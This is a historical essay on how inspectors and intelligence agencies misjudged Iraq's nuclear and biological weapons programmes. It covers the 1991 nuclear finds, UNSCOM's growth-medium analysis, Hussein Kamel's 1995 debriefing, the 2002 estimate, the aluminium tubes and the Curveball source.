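In September a team acting on intelligence entered two buildings in central Baghdad and found the programme's papers. On 23 September Iraqi officials took most of them back for about six hours and, by Iraq's later account, removed the reports on weapon design. When the team seized more papers the next day, the authorities held the inspectors in a car park for several days. One surviving progress report described work on the parts of a bomb, and payrolls showed a large, well-funded organisation. Iraqis had written these papers for one another, so they were much better evidence than Iraq's statements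 to inspectors. In October Iraq admitted that it had done weapons research.

The American target list on the eve of the war contained two nuclear sites. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty, according to FAS. Most of the others were unknown when the war began, though analysts began to suspect several of them during the bombing, including two places where Iraq tested explosives.

### How close Iraq was

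In 1988 Iraq planned to produce its first weapon in 1991, but it was running late. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) concludes, based partly on what Iraqi officials said, that a first device made with Iraqi uranium would not have been ready before late 1992. British intelligence concluded after the war that Iraq could have had one by 1993. In April 1992 a group of American, British, French and Russian weapon designers read the captured documents and reportedly saw bottlenecks that could have delayed a working bomb for at least three years. FAS reports that other experts thought Iraq could have built one in 6 to 24 months by a quicker route.

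The table compares the main judgments about the long-term programme with the earlier ones. The designers' date is their three years counted from the start of 1991.

| Judgment | When a first weapon was possible |
|---|---|
| US agencies, 1989 | Mid-to-late 1990s |
| British committee, 1990 | Late 1994 |
| Weapon designers, 1992 | 1994 or later |
| British committee, after the war | 1993 |
| IAEA, 1996 | Late 1992 at the earliest |

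The British forecast of 1990 looks surprisingly good. The Iraq Inquiry describes the post-war estimate of 1993 as two years earlier than the previous assessment, but it seems to compare the date for a first weapon with the previous assessment's date for a small stockpile, 1995. The two estimates for a first weapon differed by about one year, and the designers' view fits the original forecast. The committee was partly lucky, because it reached a reasonable date while assuming the wrong enrichment method. The American forecast was worse, though both countries' largest error was about the size of the programme.

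All these dates are forecasts, because the war stopped the work. The IAEA found no sign that Iraq had made a weapon or produced more than a few grams of usable material, whereas a bomb needs kilograms.

The crash programme is also hard to judge. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraqi officials later admitted they had planned to take the reactor fuel after a routine inspection in November 1990 and have it ready for a weapon by April 1991. A British assessment of August 1995, quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, says that Iraq did not have enough material for a device, though the Americans had thought in 1990 that it did. The amount needed depends on the weapon's design, which Iraq had not finished.

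### Why analysts and inspectors missed it

The IAEA's job was to check that the nuclear material Iraq had declared was still where it should be. Its inspectors did this correctly at Tuwaitha while scientists worked on weapons elsewhere on the same site. The regular visits helped Iraq plan, since it could take the fuel just after one inspection and have months before the next. David Kay, who led several of the 1991 inspections, thought Baghdad had cleverly manipulated the routine visits.

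Intelligence analysts could look beyond the declared sites, but they were looking for centrifuges. The British forecast assumed that Iraq was using no other method. Inspectors later found that Iraq was also using electromagnetic enrichment, which the United States had abandoned once it had a cheaper process. Even then, people called the method obsolete. Thorne objects that computers and modern magnets had improved it since the 1940s, and that Iraq's government was not trying to save money. The customs seizures of early 1990 may have made the mistake worse, because they were real evidence of a centrifuge programme and gave analysts no reason to look for another method.

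The agencies treated a lack of sightings in Iraq as evidence of absence, as some analysts had done during the missile gap, but they did not know what to look for. They learned little from a photograph of Tarmiya until someone who had worked with the old uranium enrichment machines saw it.

Iraq also spread its purchases widely, so an official who saw one shipment would have had little reason to suspect a bomb programme. It had imported uranium from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and the inspectors concluded that its purchasing network had been large, secure and highly successful. One machine for making centrifuge parts left Switzerland in February 1991, passed through Singapore and reached Jordan that July. The IAEA did not find it until November 1995, after an investigation that began with published information.

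### Later surprises in Libya and North Korea

Western governments had long suspected that Gaddafi wanted a nuclear bomb but doubted that Libya had the skills to build one. In October 2003 they had a Libya-bound ship diverted to Italy, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts. After Gaddafi renounced the programme that December, Libya handed over drawings of a nuclear weapon and revealed that it had ordered 10,000 centrifuges from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan.

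The IAEA had been inspecting Libya's research reactor at Tajura but knew nothing about these purchases. American and British intelligence were less surprised because they had already penetrated Khan's network. Libya was much further from a bomb than its purchases suggest. It had assembled only a few centrifuges and said it had enriched no uranium.

From 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea denied it for years, and by 2007 American intelligence officials had only moderate confidence that the work was continuing. In 2009 North Korea announced an enrichment programme and said the experimental phase was complete, but few outsiders took this very seriously.

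On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials showed three American visitors an enrichment hall at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. The visitors included Siegfried Hecker, a nuclear scientist at Stanford University, and Robert Carlin, the former State Department analyst who had written about dissenting footnotes. Hecker had expected a couple of dozen centrifuges, according to Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (2010). *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes a modern plant with 2,000. Hecker's slides for a talk that month, *Return trip to North Korea* (2010), quote an official complaining that no one, "including you, Dr. Hecker", had believed the 2009 announcement.

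The American accusation was therefore right about the programme's existence, but outside experts had underestimated its size. Hecker could see well over a thousand machines, but he had only his hosts' word that the machines were enriching uranium and that the uranium was only for a power reactor.

### New powers for inspectors, and more suspicious analysts

After 1991 the Security Council let IAEA inspectors in Iraq arrive unannounced, visit undeclared places and test water and plants for traces of nuclear work. Elsewhere the agency had to build up its powers slowly. In 1992 its governing board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites, and the agency began to use more intelligence from member governments. A year later it showed the board American satellite photographs and then demanded access to two suspected waste sites in North Korea, but North Korea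 refused.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its existing agreement with the agency. It requires the country to declare far more of its nuclear research and manufacturing, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. But countries can decline it. Libya had not accepted it when it bought its centrifuges, and neither had Syria when it was secretly building the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. North Korea had expelled the IAEA's inspectors the year before Hecker's visit.

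The WMD Commission calls the discovery of 1991 "humbling" and says it also strongly influenced American intelligence assessments of Iraq for years. By 1994 the American agencies agreed that Iraq was determined to rebuild its nuclear programme in secret but had not yet begun. British analysts also became more suspicious of Iraq. A 2004 review quoted by the Iraq Inquiry found that some of their assessments had used "a different 'burden of proof'" for Iraqi declarations and leaned towards the worst case.

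Some of this suspicion was justified, since Iraq had lied repeatedly and was still hiding documents, including papers on its biological weapons programme. The IAEA itself warned that finding no sign of banned work did not prove there was none. But by August 1996 its inspectors had made more than 600 monitoring visits in two years, most of them unannounced, and the agency reported no sign of banned work from the latest year's visits. Finding nothing meant much more than it had in 1990, when inspectors saw a quarter of one site.

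In October 1997, American analysts estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb once it restarted its nuclear programme. They had no firm evidence that it had restarted, but they gave this too little weight. Because six years had passed since the 1991 Gulf War, they wrote that they could not be certain whether that period had already begun. The same readiness to assume hidden work contributed to the inflated claims of 2002.

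## Iraq's biological weapons programme and the defection of Hussein Kamel

Iraq denied having an offensive biological weapons programme until July 1995. The Security Council had set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's biological, chemical and long-range missile programmes. Its inspectors challenged Iraq's denial and worked out from the country's purchases that it had probably made biological weapons agents. Politicians later gave Hussein Kamel much of the credit for exposing the programme. Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons industries and fled to Jordan in August 1995. He also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but the officials who cited him in 2002 and 2003 left this out.

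### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons. It later admitted to some military research but said the work was small and defensive. It said ten people had worked at Salman Pak, near Baghdad, until the autumn of 1990 and had produced ten papers on three kinds of bacteria.

UNSCOM tested this account by examining Iraq's supply of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. A factory making anthrax needs far more of it than a hospital, which uses a little to identify infections. According to FAS, UNSCOM reviewed all its information in autumn 1994 and tried to establish how much medium Iraq had acquired and what had become of it.

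The UN Security Council's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), which UNSCOM wrote that April, records that Iraq acknowledged a government import agency had bought very large quantities of growth medium in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals. UNSCOM put the purchase at nearly 39,000 kilograms. By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted them about 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years, in which time the hospitals would have used at most 1,000 kilograms, less than 3 percent of the purchase.

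The packages were also too large for hospitals. Growth medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals normally buy it in packages of a kilogram or less. Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, and one 100-kilogram drum would have supplied every hospital in the country for six months. The order also left out the types of medium that hospitals use most, and the types it included were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, a poison that paralyses muscles.

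Iraq called the order a one-off mistake. But UNSCOM found that Iraq had bought more medium in large packages in 1989 and 1990, and The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* puts total imports before 1991 at 42 tonnes. Meanwhile the health ministry kept buying its usual small packages, including two types of medium that the import agency had bought by the tonne a few months earlier.

Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the growth medium bought in 1988 still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the rest to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it and the paperwork after the 1991 war. It had sent none to regions that had no riots, such as Baghdad, and it had not resupplied the looted hospitals from the 22 tonnes it still had. Iraq first offered documents to support this story, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

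Outsiders could check the comparison unusually easily, because Iraq had supplied the figure for hospital use and did not deny the import. The comparison showed that Iraq's claim to have bought the growth medium for hospitals was false, but not that Iraq had made anthrax. A vaccine factory might also need medium in bulk, or Iraq might have bought it for a weapons plant that never opened.

UNSCOM therefore looked at what else Iraq had bought and built. The same import agency had acquired four machines that could fill weapons with bacteria. Iraq admitted this only when inspectors confronted it with evidence. It said bombing had destroyed the machines at Salman Pak, although it had earlier said no equipment was lost there. A dryer, supposedly for making pesticide, could produce particles of 1 to 10 thousandths of a millimetre, the size best suited to spreading germs through the air. A foreign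 supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order especially virulent strains of anthrax, although Iraq denied it.

Iraq described its Al Hakam site as one of the world's largest plants for making animal feed from microbes. It had never announced the project or let a foreign contractor visit, and it had falsified a document to import a fermenter for the plant. The building for animals had filters that could keep germs from escaping. When UNSCOM asked for the ventilation plans for the laboratories, Iraq said it had lost the page that showed them.

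Some of this evidence was confidential. In April 1995 a British minister declined to tell Parliament which Western companies had supplied Iraq, because the government did not comment in detail on what UNSCOM told it about companies (Hansard, 1995). But UNSCOM had published enough for readers to follow the main argument. UNSCOM concluded there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought these goods, and used some of them, to make biological weapons agents.

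### The admissions of July and August 1995

At the end of May, Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, offered a deal to Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM. Iraq would deal with the biological question in late June if, among other conditions, UNSCOM declared the chemical and missile investigations closed. The UN Security Council's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995), dated 20 June, repeats the "high risk" finding and adds that governments had since supplied more documents supporting it.

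On 1 July Iraqi officials told Ekéus that Iraq had run an offensive programme and made large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but they denied putting any agent into weapons. The admission was public by the end of the month, when the Indian magazine Down To Earth covered it in *Unveiling the horrors* (1995).

According to UNSCOM's October report (UN Security Council, 1995), its experts reviewed a draft declaration in July and strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its production figures to account for the missing growth medium. Iraq submitted much the same text on 4 August, still denying that it had filled any weapons. The next day Aziz warned that Iraq would stop cooperating unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions by 31 August.

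Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August and reached Amman, Jordan, the next day. On 13 August General Amer Rashid, the oil minister, invited Ekéus back and claimed that Kamel, without telling him or Aziz, had ordered technicians to hide information from the inspectors. Aziz dropped the ultimatum the next day. On 17 August Iraq disowned its latest declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the 1991 war.

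On 20 August Ekéus complained publicly that Iraq had not handed over a single document. Shortly afterwards, as his team was leaving for the airfield, Rashid asked him to stop at a farm that he said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house the inspectors found boxes of papers, microfiches and videotapes. The IAEA counted more than a hundred trunks and boxes, which held well over half a million pages, mostly about the nuclear programme. Iraq had claimed since 1991 that it had destroyed all such papers. It now admitted that a "high authority" had ordered the weapons sites to save the important ones, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Kamel had acted alone.

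Ekéus questioned Kamel in Amman on 22 August. By then UNSCOM had published its case against Iraq, Iraq had admitted making the agents and filling weapons with them, and the inspectors had the documents. The common account that Kamel revealed the programme is therefore wrong. His defection mattered mainly because Iraqi leaders had to assume that he would talk and wanted to make their own disclosures first.

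Kamel's departure still mattered a great deal. Smithson credits UNSCOM with making Iraq admit both that it had made biological agents and that it had put them into weapons, but the dates support her only on production. Although UNSCOM also suspected that Iraq had filled weapons with the agents, Iraq formally denied it three days before Kamel left and admitted it ten days after.

The larger surprises came in areas where UNSCOM had thought its work was nearly finished. In June it had been confident that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's chemical weapons. Iraq had told UNSCOM that it ended work on VX, a nerve agent, in 1988 after making small laboratory batches. UNSCOM concluded from the new documents and Iraq's later admissions that the work had continued until December 1990 and had reached industrial scale. A later UNSCOM report (UN Security Council, 1999) divides the whole disarmament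 record into the periods before and after Kamel's departure.

### What Iraq declared

According to Iraq's new account, its government had decided in 1974 to acquire biological weapons. A first institute achieved little and closed in 1978, and work resumed in 1985 at the country's main chemical weapons complex. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort and converted a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant to make botulinum toxin. In January 1991 it moved the filled weapons to four sites, where they stayed throughout the war.

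| Agent | Litres made | Litres put into weapons | Bombs | Missile warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulinum toxin | at least 19,000 | nearly 10,000 | 100 | 13 |
| Anthrax | 8,500 | about 6,500 | 50 | 10 |
| Aflatoxin | 2,200 | 1,580 | 16 | 2 |

Iraq also declared 340 litres of the bacterium that causes gas gangrene, which brings the total to just over 30,000 litres. Aflatoxin is a mould poison that can cause liver cancer but does not usually kill quickly, so it was a strange choice for a missile warhead. A test of shells filled with ricin, a plant poison, failed, and so did a tank for spraying anthrax from an aircraft.

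According to UNSCOM's October report, these figures came only from Iraq and the inspectors could not confirm them. The papers from the farm covered only a fraction of the biological work and sometimes contradicted what Iraqi scientists had said. Iraq had probably tailored its July figures to the missing medium, so a good match between the medium and the declared output would have proved little.

UNSCOM had even more trouble with Iraq's account of destroying the weapons. Iraq said that someone had given the order orally in May or June 1991, but nobody could remember the date. It showed inspectors a site where it said it had blown up the warheads, then changed its story and could not identify the place with certainty. In 1992 it had also falsely declared that it had destroyed 89 missiles, when the true number was 83, to hide its attempts to build its own missile engines.

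In January 1999 UNSCOM still could not reconcile what Iraq had made with what it had used and destroyed, because it had no firm figure for either production or destruction. Iraq might have hidden biological agent, or it might have destroyed everything and kept no proof. Politicians often treated material that was unaccounted for as if Iraq still had it.

### What Kamel said on 22 August

Kamel talked for about three hours to Ekéus, Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM and Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA, with an interpreter from the Jordanian royal court. Smidovich took the notes, which became UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995).

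The inspectors did much of the talking about biological weapons. Ekéus said he knew Iraq had put agents into bombs in December 1990, and Kamel agreed. Kamel said there had been "very few" missile warheads. Ekéus suggested 25, the number Iraq had given five days earlier, and Kamel said yes. Kamel's agreement is weak corroboration because Ekéus had supplied the figure.

Smidovich then asked whether Iraq had destroyed the weapons and agents. "Nothing remained," Kamel answered. Later he said that he himself had ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons, and that all of Iraq's biological, chemical, missile and nuclear weapons were gone. But he also said that Iraq had kept blueprints, moulds for making missile parts and two hidden missile launchers, as a first step towards resuming production.

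The inspectors had reasons to doubt him. He said first that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the inspections began, then before the inspectors came, and then in the month they arrived. He remembered little or no production of chemical weapons between the end of the war with Iran in 1988 and the Gulf War, but the VX documents contradicted this. He denied the crash programme to build a nuclear bomb that Iraq had just admitted. He also had a motive to say the weapons were gone, because he had been in charge of them and could claim credit for getting rid of them.

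But Kamel also had a motive to claim that Iraq still had anthrax. He told the inspectors that he would now work publicly against Saddam's government, and a story about hidden anthrax would have hurt it far more than saying the anthrax had been destroyed. He was also one of the few people senior enough to know about an order to destroy it.

UNSCOM did not publish what Kamel had said, and its October 1995 report records only that the meeting had produced "useful information". When a member of the British Parliament asked that month what the Jordanians and Americans had passed on from Kamel's debriefing, the minister would not comment and referred him to the new UN reports (Hansard, 1995). *Newsweek* later reported that the inspectors had kept quiet to bluff Saddam into disclosing more. That was a good reason for secrecy while Iraq was still handing over documents, but a weak one after the inspectors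 left in 1998. By then Kamel could not correct the record himself, because the regime had killed him almost immediately after he returned to Iraq in 1996.

### The testimony that officials used

In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney argued for attacking Iraq in a speech to American veterans. He said that Iraq had resumed its efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. According to *Cheney Says Peril of a Nuclear Iraq Justifies an Attack*, a press report of the speech, he named Kamel among the defectors who were his sources. Kamel could not have known what Iraq was doing in 2002, and when Zifferero asked him in 1995 whether any nuclear work continued, he said no.

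Cheney also used the farm to argue that defectors had often revealed more than inspections had (White House, *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention*, 2002). He had a point about chemical weapons and missiles, on which UNSCOM had been close to satisfied before Kamel fled. But he was wrong to suggest that Kamel's information had led the inspectors to the farm, because an Iraqi minister had sent them there two days before they met Kamel.

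Other officials were more accurate but just as selective. In October 2002 President George W. Bush said that Iraq had admitted making more than 30,000 litres of biological agents after the head of its military industries defected. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council, in the same presentation that alleged mobile germ laboratories, that Iraq had admitted making VX only after Kamel's defection produced documents. Both statements were broadly correct, but neither man mentioned Kamel's claim that the weapons no longer existed, which their listeners could not have known about.

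Someone leaked the note to *Newsweek* and the BBC in late February 2003, less than a month before the invasion. Democracy Now! reported that a CIA spokesman called *Newsweek*'s report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". The denial was false, as anyone could confirm from page 13 of the note, which the BBC put online.

Ekéus gave a better answer. According to Gilligan's *Iraq's most senior defector*, he said he had not believed Kamel about the destruction because Iraq had never proved it and some growth medium was still missing. The missing medium was weaker evidence by then, since the manufacturer's guarantee on the 1988 purchase had expired about ten years earlier. Nicholas Soames, a former British defence minister, said British intelligence had considered Kamel unreliable. Dan Plesch, a defence analyst, asked why the two governments had then used Kamel's evidence when it suited them.

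A careful official could have believed what Kamel said about past weapons, which documents supported, and doubted what he said about their destruction, which almost nothing supported. That would have justified telling the public about both statements and explaining the doubts. Tim Dowse, a senior British intelligence official, later told the Iraq Inquiry that there had been some doubt about whether Kamel was in a position to know that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons. This objection is strange because Kamel said he had ordered the destruction himself, though he might not have known whether everyone obeyed. Dowse added that Kamel had exposed a campaign of deception directed from the top, which "very much coloured our approach thereafter".

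The common account did not change after the leak either. Three weeks later, on 18 March 2003, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, told the House of Commons that Kamel had been the first to say that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched Iraq and questioned its scientists. It reported in 2004 that Iraq appeared to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and had probably destroyed the remaining bulk agent. The team could not document complete destruction, and found that Iraq had kept some bacterial cultures. It also concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, although a small number of old shells survived.

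Kamel was therefore largely right about the destruction, though the inspectors still had good reason to ask for proof. Iraq could not have proved it in 1991 without admitting that it had made biological weapons, and it lied to the inspectors for four years before admitting this.

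## The case against Iraq in 2002–2003 and Powell's presentation to the United Nations

By September 2002 the United States was preparing for a possible invasion of Iraq, and UN weapons inspectors had been gone since December 1998. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's 2004 report, notes that US intelligence agencies had never written an estimate devoted to the subject and had last assessed it jointly in December 2000. The agencies finished the secret estimate on 1 October and published an unclassified version on 4 October, according to the Iraq Inquiry. Congress voted to authorise war the following week. In both versions the agencies wrongly stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a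 nuclear weapon within the decade if left alone.

### Two versions of the estimate

In July 2003, four months after the invasion, the White House released the main findings of the secret version, so anyone can compare CIA's *Key Judgments* (2002) with the public paper, CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002).

| Subject | Secret version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the evidence | "We lack specific information on many key aspects" | Missing from the key judgments; a milder sentence in the body blames Iraqi concealment |
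| Aluminium tubes | The State and Energy departments doubt that they are for enriching uranium | "Some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Biological programme | "We judge" that it is active and mostly larger than before 1991 | It is active and mostly larger than before 1991 |
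| Drones | Probably for spreading germs, but the Air Force's intelligence director disagrees | "Most analysts" believe they are probably for spreading germs |
| Attacks on the United States | Iraq seems to be holding back, but would probably try if it feared for the regime's survival | Iraq could deliver germs "potentially against the US Homeland" |

Readers of the secret version could see from the words "we judge" that they were reading an inference. Without those words, the biological judgment looked like an observation, as if Sherman Kent's briefing officer had described the airfield's purpose in the same tone as the length of its runway.

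The change to the dissent about the tubes did more damage, because it hid from the public that the Energy Department was the one disagreeing. The department runs the laboratories with the most expertise in enriching uranium, so its doubts should have counted heavily, but the public read only that "some" specialists disagreed. Naming the department would not have exposed an agent or a satellite, so the need to protect sources and methods does not explain why its name was left out.

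On some points the public version was less alarming than the secret one. It left out the agencies' views that there was an even chance Iraq's biological weapons programme included smallpox and that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered agents. It also called the tubes "of significant concern", while most agencies had said in secret that Iraq's attempts to buy them, along with other equipment, were "compelling evidence" of a nuclear programme. Senator Bob Graham pressed the CIA to release the judgment that Iraq was holding back from attacks on the United States, and it did so in a letter to him a few days after the public version appeared.

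Publishing every caveat would not have corrected the main error either. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, according to the confidence levels listed in the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*. They also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's programmes, and they treated this failure as a sign of hidden weapons. Even after the war, the public saw little of the evidence behind these judgments. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group in Washington, complained that when the CIA released the estimate in June 2004, only 14 of its 93 pages contained any text, and nearly all of that text was already public.

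### What the tubes were for

In 2001 the United States learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. CIA analysts thought Iraq would use the tubes in centrifuges. Energy Department analysts thought they were bodies for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket.

The information needed to answer this mostly technical question was available. The WMD Commission found that Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 about a rocket whose tubes had the same alloy, dimensions and wall thickness. The Energy Department circulated these measurements in August 2001. But the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, called it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets, and this made CIA analysts more confident. The centre's two main rocket analysts later said they had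 not known the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The size of the order also pointed to rockets. With tubes this narrow, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges. The Energy Department noted that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many. In their estimate, the agencies cited the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of how much Iraq wanted the tubes, but an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for tubes made to looser specifications.

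The CIA's best argument was that Iraq wanted the tubes made more precisely than a rocket should need. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group heard that engineers had tightened the specifications to make the rockets more accurate and to satisfy an impatient boss. Some evidence did not fit this explanation, such as Iraq's acceptance of cruder home-made tubes shortly before the invasion, but the group concluded that rockets were the best explanation. Iraq had said all along that the tubes were for rockets, but CIA and Army analysts dismissed this as a cover story and so treated the correct explanation as further evidence of a nuclear programme.

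Outsiders discredited a second nuclear claim as soon as they saw the evidence. In January 2003 President Bush said that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa, a claim based partly on reports of a deal with Niger. The American embassy in Rome had received copies of the supposed contract papers in October 2002. State Department analysts quickly doubted them, but CIA analysts did not examine them for months. When the IAEA obtained copies in early 2003, it saw at once that they were forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

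### Curveball

The biological case depended mainly on Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told the BND that Iraq was making germ weapons in factories mounted on trucks. The Americans gave him the code name Curveball. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), he said that Iraq had built seven production units, that three had begun making agents, and that he could identify the engineers and the sites. He also said that an accident in 1998 had killed 12 people.

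The BND would not let the Americans question him, saying he refused to speak to them. It passed summaries to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. DIA officers did not try to find out whether he was truthful. They told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that analysts should judge the information. The analysts could check whether his account was technically plausible, but they could not question him. British officials had been able to question Pasechnik themselves.

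American statements about the trucks became more confident even though the main source stayed the same. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile production units. In the estimate the next month, the agencies attributed this claim to "multiple sensitive sources."

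### The warnings

The first warning came in May 2000, when an American official working with the CIA met Curveball to look for medical signs that he had been near the accident. The tests were inconclusive, but Curveball seemed badly hung over. He also spoke excellent English, although the BND had said that Americans could not meet him partly because he didn't speak it. By early 2001 the BND was calling him "out of control" and could not find him.

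None of this showed that he was lying, since a heavy drinker can still give accurate information. But in 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite photographs contradicted his account of Djerf al-Naddaf, the site near Baghdad where he said the trucks operated. The photographs showed a wall across the route he had described. American analysts set this aside because the rest of his story seemed plausible, and guessed that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to mislead anyone studying the photographs. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of people it would normally consider fabricators.

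That autumn the CIA officer who handled relations with Germany asked a BND representative over lunch for access to Curveball. According to the officer, the representative replied that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the BND would deny having said so. In December the officer's deputy argued at a CIA meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. A biological weapons analyst answered that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source, and she prevailed. The next day the BND again refused access but agreed that the United States could use the information publicly if it protected the source.

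On 27 January 2003, nine days before Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, the CIA's station in Germany advised headquarters to think very seriously before using an unverifiable source on such an important subject. A CIA officer later said that he had also warned the agency's deputy director, John McLaughlin, in person, and had told its director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the speech that the German reporting had problems. Both men said they did not remember these warnings. The WMD Commission was confident that some version of the doubts had reached McLaughlin but found no evidence that anyone told Powell.

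### The other sources

Several pieces of evidence seemed to analysts to support Curveball's story, but most showed only that it was possible. An engineer could have made up a story about a germ truck that fit all of them. UN inspectors had once found Iraqi military papers discussing "mobile fermentation". An American contractor drew up designs from the processes Curveball described, and a laboratory judged them workable, according to *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006). Some buildings were where he had said they were.

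The article also suggests why some of the sources may have agreed. In 1998 the UN inspector Scott Ritter told Ahmed Chalabi, the leader of an exile group called the Iraqi National Congress, that he suspected Iraq might have mobile laboratories. If Chalabi's people passed this on, later defectors could have repeated Ritter's guess to officials who took it for new information. The CIA found no evidence that the group had coached Curveball himself.

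Only three other people were said to have described mobile units, each in a single report. An asylum seeker told the Americans in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities, but withdrew the claim in October 2003. A major whom the Iraqi National Congress had introduced to the DIA said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 warning that he was a fabricator, but it never recalled his original report, so analysts kept using it, including in the October estimate. The third described fermenters on trucks and railway cars. His details remain classified, but the WMD Commission counts his report among those that proved problematic.

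### What Powell said

Powell spent several days at CIA headquarters removing claims he considered weak. A DIA official who knew about the notice on the major attended two of the sessions but did not realise that the draft relied on the major. On 5 February 2003 Powell told the Security Council that "every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources", according to the White House's *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003).

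He then said, "We have firsthand descriptions of biological weapons factories on wheels and on rails." He claimed that Iraq had at least seven of them and that within months they could make as much biological agent as Iraq admitted producing before the 1991 war (United Nations). He said his main source was an engineer who had supervised one of the factories and had been present during production runs and the fatal accident. Powell called this an eyewitness account, said other sources had corroborated it, and described three of those sources, the last of whom was the major. He showed drawings of the trucks and held up a small vial to show how little dry anthrax had been in an envelope sent to the Senate in 2001 (PBS (2003)).

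Five senior BND officials later told the Los Angeles Times (Drogin and Goetz) that the Americans had exaggerated. They said Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. This is hard to reconcile with the American medical examination of May 2000, which was meant to test his claim to have been at the accident. The BND had reason to play down what it had passed on, but the Americans probably did strengthen the story, since Curveball had said that only three of the seven factories had begun production.

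Powell was more open about the tubes than about the trucks, for which his listeners had only his assurance that the witnesses were reliable. He told the Council that experts disagreed about the tubes and gave his reasons for suspecting they were meant for centrifuges. His listeners could compare those reasons with the view of the IAEA, which had examined the evidence and thought the tubes were probably for rockets.

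Powell's recordings and photographs were real but ambiguous. In one intercepted call, an officer passed on orders about looking for "forbidden ammo" in scrap and abandoned areas. Powell called this part of a system of hiding things. But by his own account, Iraq had promised the inspectors ten days earlier to search for leftover chemical warheads, so the officers may have been carrying out that promise. He also showed satellite photographs of bunkers at Taji and said Iraq had cleared out chemical weapons before an inspection. Hans Blix, who led the new UN inspection commission, told the Council on 14 February that the pictures had been taken several weeks apart and that the movement could have been routine.

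### The search of Djerf al-Naddaf

The inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, so they could check Curveball's story in person. On 8 February, three days after Powell's speech, a UN team searched the warehouse at Djerf al-Naddaf. It found a seed-processing site with solid walls where Curveball had described doors for the trucks. Swabs from the building showed no trace of biological agents.

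Clean swabs in 2003 could not prove that nobody had made germs there in 1998, and any trucks could have left by then. The walls were much stronger evidence, because they contradicted his account of how the site worked and confirmed what satellite photographs had shown two years earlier.

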